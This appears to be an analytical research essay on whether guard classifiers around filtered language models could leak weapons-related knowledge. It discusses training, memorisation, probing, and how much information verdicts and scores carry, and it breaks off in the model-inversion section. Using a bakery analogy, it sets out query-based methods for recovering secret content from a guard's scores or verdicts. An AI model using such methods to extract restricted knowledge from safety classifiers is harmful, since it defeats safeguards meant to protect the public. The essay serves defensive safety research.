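# Extracting Hazardous Knowledge from Guard Classifiers

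## What a guard does and what it could leak

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, a small part of which bears on how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such material, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusals. As further protection, a developer can remove the hazardous documents from the training data. This produces a filtered generator, a model that generates text but never learned the dangerous part. A developer can also put a guard around the generator. A guard is a classifier, usually a language model itself, that reads prompts or answers and judges whether they contain forbidden content. Anthropic (2025) released Claude Opus 4 with deployment protections aimed at a narrow set of weapons-related tasks.

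The two protections are in slight tension. To block a hazardous answer, a guard has to recognise one, and developers train it to do so on examples. The knowledge they removed from the generator's training data may therefore re-enter the system through the guard's. How much of it does and whether an outsider could then extract it depend on how guards work and what counts as extraction.

### Filtered generators

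In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without biothreat-related documents. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the dropped documents and restored those it judged harmless.

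They used harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind as a proxy to measure what the models had failed to learn. Their test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model is never shown the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

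The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models (training them further) on biothreat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

Filtering did not remove the models' ability to use hazardous text when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a different safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

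This is a good reason to put a guard around a filtered generator, since a user can paste in a document and a search tool can fetch one. Another reason is that filtering removes only some of the hazardous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering at Anthropic cut a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

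A filtered model can also learn the missing material with less fine-tuning than the 300 million tokens suggest. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model of about one billion parameters needed before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. It needed 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million if it had also been pushed away from medical text at intervals during pretraining. These results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the models are smaller and predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about it. But they make it hard to assume that a filtered model knows nothing about the filtered subject.

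*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left certain data out of training. A linear probe, which is a small classifier fitted to a model's internal activations, predicted virulence about as well as a model without the filtering.

### From text to verdict

The best-documented guards for weapons material are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and what isn't. Anthropic's public summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

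A language model without refusal training then writes prompts covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers have these examples translated, paraphrased, and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They add ordinary harmless text so that the guard doesn't learn to block all text that mentions a chemical, then fine-tune a language model on all of this data.

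The 2025 system had two such guards. One read the user's prompt. The other read the answer as the generator wrote it and produced a new score after every token. If $z_t$ is the raw number that the guard computes from the first $t$ tokens, the simplest form of the score is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Once $s_t$ passes a fixed threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training pushes the score at every position towards the label of the full text, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

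Sharma and colleagues added another term to the training objective for this output guard, which trained it to predict the next token of the same texts, to keep training stable. So the network that learned to label the harmful examples was also trained, to some extent, to write them.

This worked fairly well as a barrier. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for commercial use. A later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But Anthropic reports that one entrant found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public trial of the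 system.

Attackers had two habits that the separate guards handled badly. They scattered a request in pieces through an innocent-looking document, and they had the generator answer in code words or riddles. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Running that on everything is expensive, so a linear probe on the generator's own activations screens all traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges the system combines the two raw numbers,

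$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}},$$

and decides on the result. In a month of trial on live traffic the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost at roughly 1%.

The probe works by reading the generator's internal state, so it may have less to read in a filtered generator that was never trained on the hazardous material. The Evo 2 result suggests there could still be something to read. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this case.

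### The puzzle

In these red-teaming exercises, the generator contained the hazardous knowledge. Sharma and colleagues graded each attack by comparing its output with what the same generator produces without any safeguards. Attackers only had to get past the guard, so they had no reason to care what knowledge it contained. With a filtered generator, getting past the guard gives access to a model with much less hazardous knowledge, and the guard may contain more of it than any other part of the system.

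How much a guard needs to know depends on its task. Separating mustard from mustard gas takes hardly any chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the first tier of one OpenAI safeguard decides only whether a text is about biology, which a model could do by recognising common biology terms. Riddles and code words are harder. To recognise that "food flavouring" stands for a reagent, a guard must presumably follow the content well enough to notice that the steps only make sense for something else. This creates some tension, because the need to catch disguised text pushes developers to build guards that understand more.

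### What an outsider can see

What could come out of a guard depends on the access level, which is what an outsider can observe of it.

An outsider with access only to verdicts can submit text and learn whether the system blocked it. An ordinary user of a guarded chatbot has roughly this access. A guard that cuts answers off midway reveals slightly more, because the point where the answer stops hints at which words triggered the guard.

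With access to scores, the outsider sees the number behind the verdict. Two texts that both pass might score 0.02 and 0.41, so the outsider can tell which is closer to the threshold.

With access to the weights, the outsider can run the guard as often as they like, with nobody logging the queries. They can also compute the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The gradient estimates the effects of all small changes at once, while someone with only scores has to try changes one at a time.

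Anthropic has not released the weights of its guards, but those of Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are open to download. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a pair of open guards built on Anthropic's constitutional method, with 46 policies and more than 1.2 million training examples. For each prompt, the guard returns a verdict, the most likely category of harm and a confidence value. If the operator passed on all three, even someone without the weights could learn a good deal from the guard. The report's section on responsible release covers what the guard might miss, but not whether the weights might reveal anything about the training examples.

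### Five things that could leak

"Leaking hazardous knowledge" covers outcomes that differ a lot in seriousness. An example with a harmless secret makes them easier to distinguish. Suppose a bakery sells a honey cake with a secret recipe. Its customer chatbot is a filtered generator that has never seen the recipe, and a guard blocks any message that would reveal it. A rival bakery starts experimenting with the guard.

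At a minimum, the rival can learn which topics are secret. The guard blocks talk of the flour and of how long the batter rests but allows talk of the icing, so the rival learns that the secret involves the flour and the resting time, but not the details. For weapons guards, some of this is already public. Sharma and colleagues published the list of chemical-weapons topics behind one of their classifiers.

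Telltale terms and names are more specific. If a sentence about chestnut flour sets off the guard and the same sentence about rye flour doesn't, the rival has probably found an ingredient. Some classifiers contain little more than a list of such terms. One data filter that Chen and colleagues tried simply measured how densely a document used names from a list of sensitive names, so anyone who reconstructed the list would have everything the filter contained.

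A guard could also leak its ability to tell a correct procedure from a wrong one. Say the recipe comes down to eight decisions with five plausible options each, which makes 390,625 possible versions. A guard that reacts only to the topic treats them all alike, so it doesn't help the rival choose between them. If the guard reacts only to the one correct recipe, the rival can use it to check guesses but may have to try hundreds of thousands of versions. But if the score rises a little with each correct choice, the rival can settle the decisions one by one from the scores alone, in at most 40 trials.

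Real guards may not be able to tell correct procedures from incorrect ones. Sharma and colleagues labelled their examples by whether they were harmful, not whether they were accurate, and a flawed procedure for a forbidden purpose still counts as harmful. They describe removing refusals from the synthetic data but don't mention removing factual errors. A guard might learn something about correctness in pretraining, but training on these labels does little to make its score reflect that.

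A guard that scored correctness would leak something valuable, because an attacker could use it as an automatic grader. Anthropic points out that participants in its public trial had such a grader to check whether their answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions, which is far slower and harder.

A guard could also leak passages of its training text. In the bakery example, the rival recovers a line from the recipe card word for word, "rest the batter overnight in the cellar before folding in the whites". How bad this is depends on where the text came from. A guard trained on real technical documents could leak real technical sentences, while one trained on synthetic examples could leak only what another language model wrote, including its mistakes. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that people trying to fine-tune the knowledge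 back into a filtered model are limited by a shortage of good text on the subject, and passages recovered in bulk might help them.

The last is a complete working procedure, with every ingredient, quantity, temperature and step in order. Someone who has never baked can follow it and make the cake.

### Why the complete procedure matters most

The usual measure of harm here is uplift, the increase in what a person can do beyond what their other sources already allow. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that merely repeats what its search tool finds offers limited uplift, because the person could have used the search tool directly. A guard that leaks a sentence from a published textbook also offers limited uplift, because the person could have read the textbook.

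According to Sharma and colleagues, information has to be reliably accurate to give a non-expert significant uplift, because a non-expert can't check it. It also has to be detailed and specific, and cover the great majority of the questions that come up along the way. A list of topics meets none of these conditions, and a handful of terms or stray passages covers too few of those questions.

They also give a toy model in which the chance of success falls steeply as coverage drops. A process has $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. Each step works with probability 0.95 if the person has detailed instructions, 0.5 with about half the detail, and 0.05 otherwise. With full instructions, a ten-step process succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. Without instructions for one of the steps, the probability falls to $0.95^9 \times 0.05$, about 3%.

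Sharma and colleagues used the model to estimate how much a guard reduces an attacker's chance of success. They assumed an attacker as good as their best red-teamer, who gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. Over 50 steps, this makes overall success about 36,000 times less likely than a 0.95 chance per step would. Their own simulation gives a median reduction of about five orders of magnitude.

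These numbers are unreliable, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The probabilities are assumptions rather than measurements from a trial with real people. In practice, the steps are not independent, and someone who fails can often look things up and try again. The model also describes a beginner. An expert who already knows nine of the ten steps would gain a great deal from the missing one, and a single leaked term might be enough. Fragments are of little use to anyone else until they add up to nearly the whole process.

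### What evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to extract weapons knowledge from a guard. The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers measured how often people got past the guards to the generator, not whether they could extract knowledge from the guards themselves.

A score built for safety can also serve as a target, and the nearest real case comes from drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment in which the team took software that designs molecules and normally avoids predicted toxicity, and reversed that preference. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours on an old Mac, including known chemical weapons.

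This case is far from an example of a leaking guard, though. The software could already design molecules, and its score predicted how toxic each one would be, whereas a guard's score may reflect only whether a text is on a forbidden topic. A molecular structure is also not a procedure for making the molecule. And as the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses, nobody synthesised or tested the candidates, so the experiment showed how easily the search can be reversed, but not that the molecules it found were toxic.

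Everything else comes from harmless stand-ins, such as face classifiers and models trained on reviews or code. These experiments can show that an extraction route exists and roughly how much effort it takes. Applying the results to guards takes some care, because the tasks differ in ways that affect what can leak. A face classifier typically has a separate label for each person, so raising the score for one label narrows the search to one face. A guard may have a single label, "hazardous", that covers many thousands of unrelated texts, so a high score for that label gives much less information about any one of them.

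## What training leaves inside a guard

Most guards start as a backbone, a language model pretrained on general text, and inherit what it learned. Developers then fine-tune the backbone on texts labelled hazardous or harmless according to a rule, such as the constitution behind Anthropic's guards. The backbone, the labelled texts and the rule all contribute to what the guard knows.

Chen and colleagues tried several filters for pretraining data that combine these sources differently. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution in its prompt. It had no labelled examples, so all its knowledge came from the backbone and the rule. Another had no pretrained backbone and learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs signal harm. A third, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, used all three sources.

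On test documents written by a language model, the prompted filter reached an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.) A large model can therefore recognise this material without labelled examples, and deleting sensitive documents from a guard's training set would not remove the knowledge already in its backbone. But the labelled examples did matter on real data. When Chen and colleagues added the prompted filter as a second check on real pretraining documents, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions, although the filtering was meant to make it do worse. They suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle to convey in a prompt and easier to learn from examples.

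### Two training losses

What a model takes from its examples depends on its loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a text $x$ with the correct label $y$, a guard's classification loss is

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the guard gives to that label. A generator's next-token loss has a similar term for every token in the text:

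$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With logarithms to base 2, both losses are in bits.

A low next-token loss on a text means that the model is likely to write that text. For example, the bakery's recipe card has the line "rest the batter overnight in the cellar before folding in the whites", which is 12 tokens if each word counts as one. A generator that has never seen the card might give "cellar" a probability of one in a thousand, which is a loss of about 10 bits. Training can reduce this loss only by making "cellar" more likely at that point. If training raises the probability of every word to 0.9, the loss on the whole line is only 1.8 bits, and the generator will write the line exactly in $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of attempts.

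The guard only has to label the line. Suppose "batter" and "whites" are enough for it to give the label "secret" a probability of 0.99. Its classification loss is then about 0.01 bits. That loss would be the same if the line said the batter rested in the attic, so it doesn't reward learning which room it was.

Some classifiers use the next-token loss anyway. Chen and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a model to predict the text of harmful documents, then flagging any document that this model predicted much better than the original model did. This filter contains a generator trained on the material it is supposed to detect, so a leak of its weights would be much more serious than a leak of an ordinary classifier's. Anthropic's 2025 output guard, which Sharma and colleagues trained with both losses, falls between this filter and an ordinary classifier.

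The type of backbone matters too. BERT, a Google language model that many text classifiers build on, learns by filling in words hidden in a sentence. To turn it into a classifier using the method in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a developer attaches a new output layer, fine-tunes the rest of the network, and stops using the part that predicted words. The classifier outputs labels, and someone would have to reattach or retrain the missing part before it could predict words again.

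### The labels of one filter

O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier in their *Deep Ignorance* pipeline to review documents caught by the blocklist. They built it on ModernBERT-Large, a newer BERT-type model with 395 million parameters, and trained it on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 contained the biological proxy knowledge.

Only 15,231 of the positives were original scientific papers from an expert-curated collection. Another 45,801 were rewrites of such papers as lectures, exams or articles by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which O'Brien and colleagues added so that the filter would recognise the material outside journals. The remaining 6,485 were web documents that a larger Llama model had labelled positive. About two thirds of the positive documents from which the filter could have memorised passages are therefore paraphrases by a small language model.

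A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and slightly less if one answer is more common. Here the share of positives is $p = 0.341$, so each label carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.93 \text{ bits}.$$

The labels carry about 183,000 bits in total, or 23 kilobytes, roughly the size of 4,000 words of plain text. Someone who already had the documents could learn no more than that from the labels.

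The filter could hold more than 23 kilobytes of hazardous knowledge, because training exposes the network to the documents as well as their labels, and the backbone already contained knowledge before that training began.

### How a classifier stores its inputs

The simplest kind of classifier shows how the documents get into the weights. It represents a text as a list of numbers $x$, multiplies them by its weights $w$, and turns the result into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the label $y$ is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless, one training step changes the weights as follows:

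$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(s - y)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The label affects only the single number $s - y$. The rest of the update is $x$ itself, so each step adds a scaled copy of the document's representation to the weights. In a deep network the update is more complicated, but it still depends on the whole input.

A document that the classifier already labels correctly and confidently barely changes the weights, because $s - y$ is close to zero. An unusual document that it gets wrong changes them much more. Thousands of these updates accumulate in the same weights, so a document can influence them without being recoverable.

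For some tasks, an accurate classifier has to memorise its training inputs. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved this in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) for a task where the inputs are strings of zeros and ones from many groups. Each group fixes the values at certain positions and leaves the others random, and the classifier has to name the group. If the training data contains only one example of a group, the learner can't tell which positions matter, so it has to keep almost everything. With $n$ examples of $d$ bits each, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all $nd$ bits, including many irrelevant to the task. The theoretical paper *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also suggests that learners have to memorise when they have only one relevant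 example.

A guard's training set could easily include the only document on some obscure subtopic. But the proof applies only partly to guards. In Brown and colleagues' task each group has its own label, whereas a guard usually gives every hazardous subtopic the same one. A learner also has to store less as it gets more examples of each group, and the *Deep Ignorance* filter was trained on about four versions of most of its hazardous papers. Finally, the theorem covers how much information the weights contain, not whether anyone could extract it. Brown and colleagues did recover lone examples from small classifiers trained on artificial data. Researchers can test whether extraction works on text models by planting sentences in the training data and trying to recover them.

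The filter has enough room to memorise text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. The generators stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the filter's 395 million parameters could hold 178 megabytes, nearly 8,000 times as much as the labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or about 100 to 200 megabytes for a model of this size.

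These figures come from generators and show how much a network of this size might hold, not how much the filter memorised. Pretraining has presumably used up much of that capacity. Morris and colleagues also found that once the training text exceeds a model's capacity, the model stores less about individual texts and relies more on general patterns.

### A list of blocked terms

The blocklist in the same pipeline contains cruder knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built it by having the larger Llama model extract technical terms from the 15,231 original papers, then check each term again in isolation. They kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the hazardous topics. The final list of 6,178 terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 58% of the documents it caught were relevant. That share fell to 44% when they added web documents to the test.

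The published sample includes "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", which appear in standard medical textbooks. The list shows that each term is associated with the topic, but not what the term means, how it relates to the others, or how someone would use it. Still, anyone who obtained the list could read it directly, which matters for guards that developers build entirely from lists of indicators.

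A trained guard may have learned much of a list of sensitive names without anyone giving it the list. Chen and colleagues combined their fine-tuned filter with such a list and found no consistent improvement. They suggest that the filter was already catching much of the material that contained those names.

### Reading a model with probes

The backbone's knowledge is harder to inspect than a list of words, but one way to test it is to have the model complete factual sentences. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, rewrote facts as sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word above about 21,000 others.

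The largest BERT model got 32.3% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts right on its first guess. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0%. The correct word was among BERT's top ten guesses about 60% of the time. It did best on one-to-one pairings, such as countries and their capitals, at 74.5%.

This test can underestimate what a model knows, because a different wording might have produced the right answer. It can also overestimate what the model knows. Petroni and colleagues point out that BERT may only have learned which words tend to occur together, and later work found that BERT tends to guess French citizenship for people with French-sounding names. The test also allows only one-word answers, and a procedure takes far more than one word to describe. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021) extended the method to 49,000 biomedical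 facts, which are harder to test, partly because many answers are longer than one token.

Unlike the original BERT, a guard has had further training for another task. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, measured how many facts BERT retains after such training. They fine-tuned BERT for several tasks and froze its weights. Since a fine-tuned model may no longer have a working word predictor, they trained a new one for each of the 12 layers and repeated the fact-completion test.

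Every kind of fine-tuning caused some forgetting, mostly in the last layers. A model trained to find answers in a passage forgot 53% of the facts, while one trained to rank passages by their relevance to a search query forgot 35%. Ranking is the closest of these tasks to a guard's job, since in both the model reads a text and scores it. Wallat and colleagues think ranking preserved more facts because judging relevance depends on knowing how things relate.

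The ranking model could also still predict words. With the new predictor, its loss on ordinary text was 2.06, compared with 2.12 for the original BERT. The comparison slightly favours the ranking model, because only its predictor had extra training on this kind of text. Still, fine-tuning a model to give scores doesn't necessarily destroy what it needs to produce text.

Wallat and colleagues also measured how many new facts models learned from the fine-tuning data. Models trained on word prediction scored 26.5%, and those trained on ranking scored 16.5%. So training a model to score text can teach it facts from that text, though less effectively than training it to predict the words.

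In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used probes to test how much information about grammar and meaning, rather than facts, could still be read from BERT's activations after fine-tuning. A probe can do well by learning the task itself, so they also probed a network with random weights. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another, a probe for relations between things mentioned in a sentence lost less than one point from a score of 79.5, compared with a loss of about 40 points on the random network.

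Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers, and sentences unlike the fine-tuning data produced nearly the same activations as before. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, likewise found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels apart but largely preserves their original arrangement. A model can therefore keep information that its new task never uses.

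All these experiments used small models and everyday language, so the percentages won't apply to a modern guard. But the results make it likely that a guard whose backbone learned hazardous facts still has a good share of them.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Developers could avoid this by starting from a backbone that never learned the hazardous facts, as long as it could still recognise the subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, out of the pretraining data. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

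Yet linear probes on the filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as probes on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. The probes did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can detect that a text is unlike its training data. This is enough to recognise medical text, which the filter removed, but not to distinguish between branches of medicine.

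Their own filter also needed little medical knowledge. They pretrained small models for the job, and one version drew half of its pretraining text from biomedical papers. This raised the F1 score from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and lowered it from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The result suggests that recognising a subject takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it. It doesn't show that a guard needs no medical knowledge, because both versions had seen some medical text.

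A backbone that lacks the hazardous knowledge might be enough for a guard that blocks a whole subject. The guard would probably do poorly at separating allowed from forbidden questions within the subject, and it might miss hazardous content written in code words or riddles, because the words themselves would be familiar.

### What a person could use

A probe can find information that nobody could easily turn into an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this gap in three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined a model's knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of answer pairs, one correct ($a$) and one incorrect ($b$), in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

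$$K_q = \frac{\#\{(a,b) : S(q,a) > S(q,b)\}}{\#\{(a,b)\}}.$$

The score $S$ can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or from a linear probe trained on its activations to recognise correct answers. On roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the output scores did. The gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another.

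For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found this only because they already had the right answer and added it to the answers being ranked. Someone who didn't know it would have seen 1,000 wrong answers and had no way to find the right one.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies similar failures by giving a model only the first token of an answer and checking whether it can produce the rest. The paper also cites 2026 research in which frontier models' main limitation was recalling facts, not storing them.

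Hidden knowledge is more useful to someone who can come up with good candidate answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's default answer. How much a person could extract from a guard this way therefore depends on what they already know or can generate before consulting it.

Many probes reveal even less, because they only identify a category. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect whether someone had specialised an image generator to produce illegal abuse imagery, without producing any such imagery themselves. They fed random noise through the modified generators, recorded the internal activations, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reliably detected the specialisation but didn't show what any particular training image looked like.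 A probe that finds "hazardous biology" in a guard would likewise show only that the guard recognises the subject, which its developers already knew.

### Looking hazardous and being correct

Like the labels for Anthropic's guards, the labels for data filters don't depend on whether a text is accurate. In the *Deep Ignorance* data, a paper was labeled positive because experts had put it in the collection on that topic, and its rewrites got the same label. If the small Llama model garbled a step while turning a paper into a lecture, the lecture still counted as positive. Chen and colleagues made the harmful documents for their test by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions related to weapons. An answer counted as harmful because of the question, even if the answer was wrong.

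Rathi and Radford's experiments show that text can be on topic without being correct. They gave their models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers separately for relevance, coherence and correctness. Answers from the models with token-level filtering were about 4 times less relevant and coherent than those from unfiltered models, but 10 times less correct. One answer called dry lips a symptom of cancer. A guard against medical text should flag that sentence, but a high score would not mean that it was true.

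Some detectors have trouble even separating harmful requests from those that only sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four families of language models. The probes clearly did better than a method that looked only at the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. This is only indirect evidence about whether guards can judge if an answer is correct, since the probes judged requests rather than answers and are simpler than a full guard. Still, a detector that reacts this strongly to how a request sounds seems unlikely to detect a technical error in an answer, such as a wrong temperature in one step.

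Correctness could affect a guard's score in other ways. Developers who want fewer false alarms might label only workable procedures as hazardous, which would train the guard to distinguish them from unworkable ones. The filter that Chen and colleagues trained on next-token prediction might also score the two somewhat differently, because its score depends on the probability of each word. A model trained on many examples of the correct temperature will usually assign it a higher probability than a wrong one.

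A large general-purpose model acting as a guard may well be able to judge whether a procedure would work, if it knows the subject. But if its prompt contains only a constitution, its task is to judge whether the text breaks the rules, and an outsider who can't change the prompt sees only that judgement.

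## What can be learned from verdicts and scores

Without the weights, an outsider can only submit texts to the guard and see its outputs. What they can learn depends on how much information each output contains and whether that information relates to the hazardous content.

### Bits per answer

Like a yes-or-no training label, a verdict carries at most one bit. After $n$ verdicts there are at most $2^n$ different sequences of answers, even if the outsider chooses each question in the light of the earlier answers. Each sequence can lead to only one final guess. If the secret is one of $N$ equally likely possibilities, the probability of guessing it correctly is therefore at most

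$$\frac{2^n}{N},$$

and nobody can be certain of it with fewer than $\log_2 N$ verdicts. In short, $n$ verdicts give at most $n$ bits about the guard.

Most verdicts give less than that. If the outsider is already 99% sure that the guard will let a text through, the verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average.

A score can carry more information than a verdict. If it has $k$ distinguishable values, each answer gives up to $\log_2 k$ bits. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimals has 101 values, so each answer gives up to about 6.7 bits.

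These are upper limits on information of any kind, including information that has nothing to do with hazards. For example, a hundred two-decimal scores could carry 666 bits, all of them about how the guard reacts to punctuation.

### A recipe with ten settings

Suppose the bakery's honey cake comes down to ten settings, such as the resting time and the oven temperature, with 100 options each. That makes $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible recipes, and singling one out takes

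$$10 \log_2 100 \approx 66 \text{ bits}.$$

So the rival bakery needs at least 67 verdicts to be certain of the recipe. It could get close to this minimum by asking whether the right temperature lies in the upper half of the range, then which half of that half, and so on. Seven answers would then determine each setting, and 70 would determine the whole recipe. But a guard only classifies the texts it receives, so the number of verdicts needed depends on what makes its answer change.

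If the score reflects each setting separately, the rival tries options for the resting time until the score rises, then moves on to the temperature. This takes at most $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ queries.

If the guard reacts only to the complete, correct recipe, each query rules out one of $10^{20}$ possibilities. The rival would need $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average, which would take about 1.6 million years at a million per second. The secret is only 66 bits long, but almost every answer is a "no" that the rival could have predicted, and the first one provides less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit.

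In one intermediate case, the rival sees only verdicts, and the guard blocks any recipe with at least six correct settings. A random recipe has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of having that many, so the rival can expect to make about five billion attempts before the first block.

Once a recipe is blocked, the rival changes one setting at a time, which takes ten queries. If the block disappears, that setting was correct. The rival then makes one correct setting wrong, which leaves the recipe just below the threshold, and tries options for each of the four unknown settings until the block returns. This takes at most another 396 queries. Finding the first blocked recipe takes nearly all the work, and a rival who already knew six of the settings could skip that step.

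### What makes a text guard's score change

A text guard is probably unlike any of these. Its score probably jumps when the forbidden topic and its vocabulary appear, and changes little as the details become more accurate. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, but the training labels suggest it, since they don't depend on accuracy.

Such a guard would block all $10^{20}$ recipes. A "yes" every time is as uninformative as a "no" every time.

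Scores would still differ slightly between recipes, say 0.993 for one oven temperature and 0.996 for another. Much of this variation presumably comes from wording and length. But if most of the training examples gave the correct temperature, recipes with that temperature might score slightly higher on average, and a rival who made enough queries could look for that difference.

Here is a rough calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the correct option raises the raw number behind the score by $\delta = 0.1$, while rewording the same recipe shifts that number with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$. The rival averages over $m$ rewordings of each option. For the difference between two averages to reach twice its standard error,

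$$m = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 800.$$

For 1,000 options in all, this comes to 800,000 queries, and picking the best of 100 options reliably would take several times more. That is a lot of traffic to send to a monitored service, but far fewer than $10^{20}$ queries, so it isn't enough for a guard to be mostly insensitive to correctness. However, averaging removes only random variation. If the guard scores a wrong temperature higher because it is more common in its training data, more queries will only make the rival more confident of the wrong answer.

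### Recovering faces from scores

The experiments closest to this kind of search are on model inversion, the search for inputs that a trained model scores highly in order to learn what it was trained on. The best-known early study is *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015).

One experiment used a decision tree, a classifier made of a branching series of questions, trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak. The 332 respondents had also said whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The attacker knew all but two of a person's other answers, both yes-or-no, so four queries covered every possibility. The method's guesses that someone had admitted to cheating were right 85.7% of the time, but they identified only 21.1% of the people who had. On a larger survey about marriage, with a different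 sensitive question, only 38.8% of comparable guesses were right.

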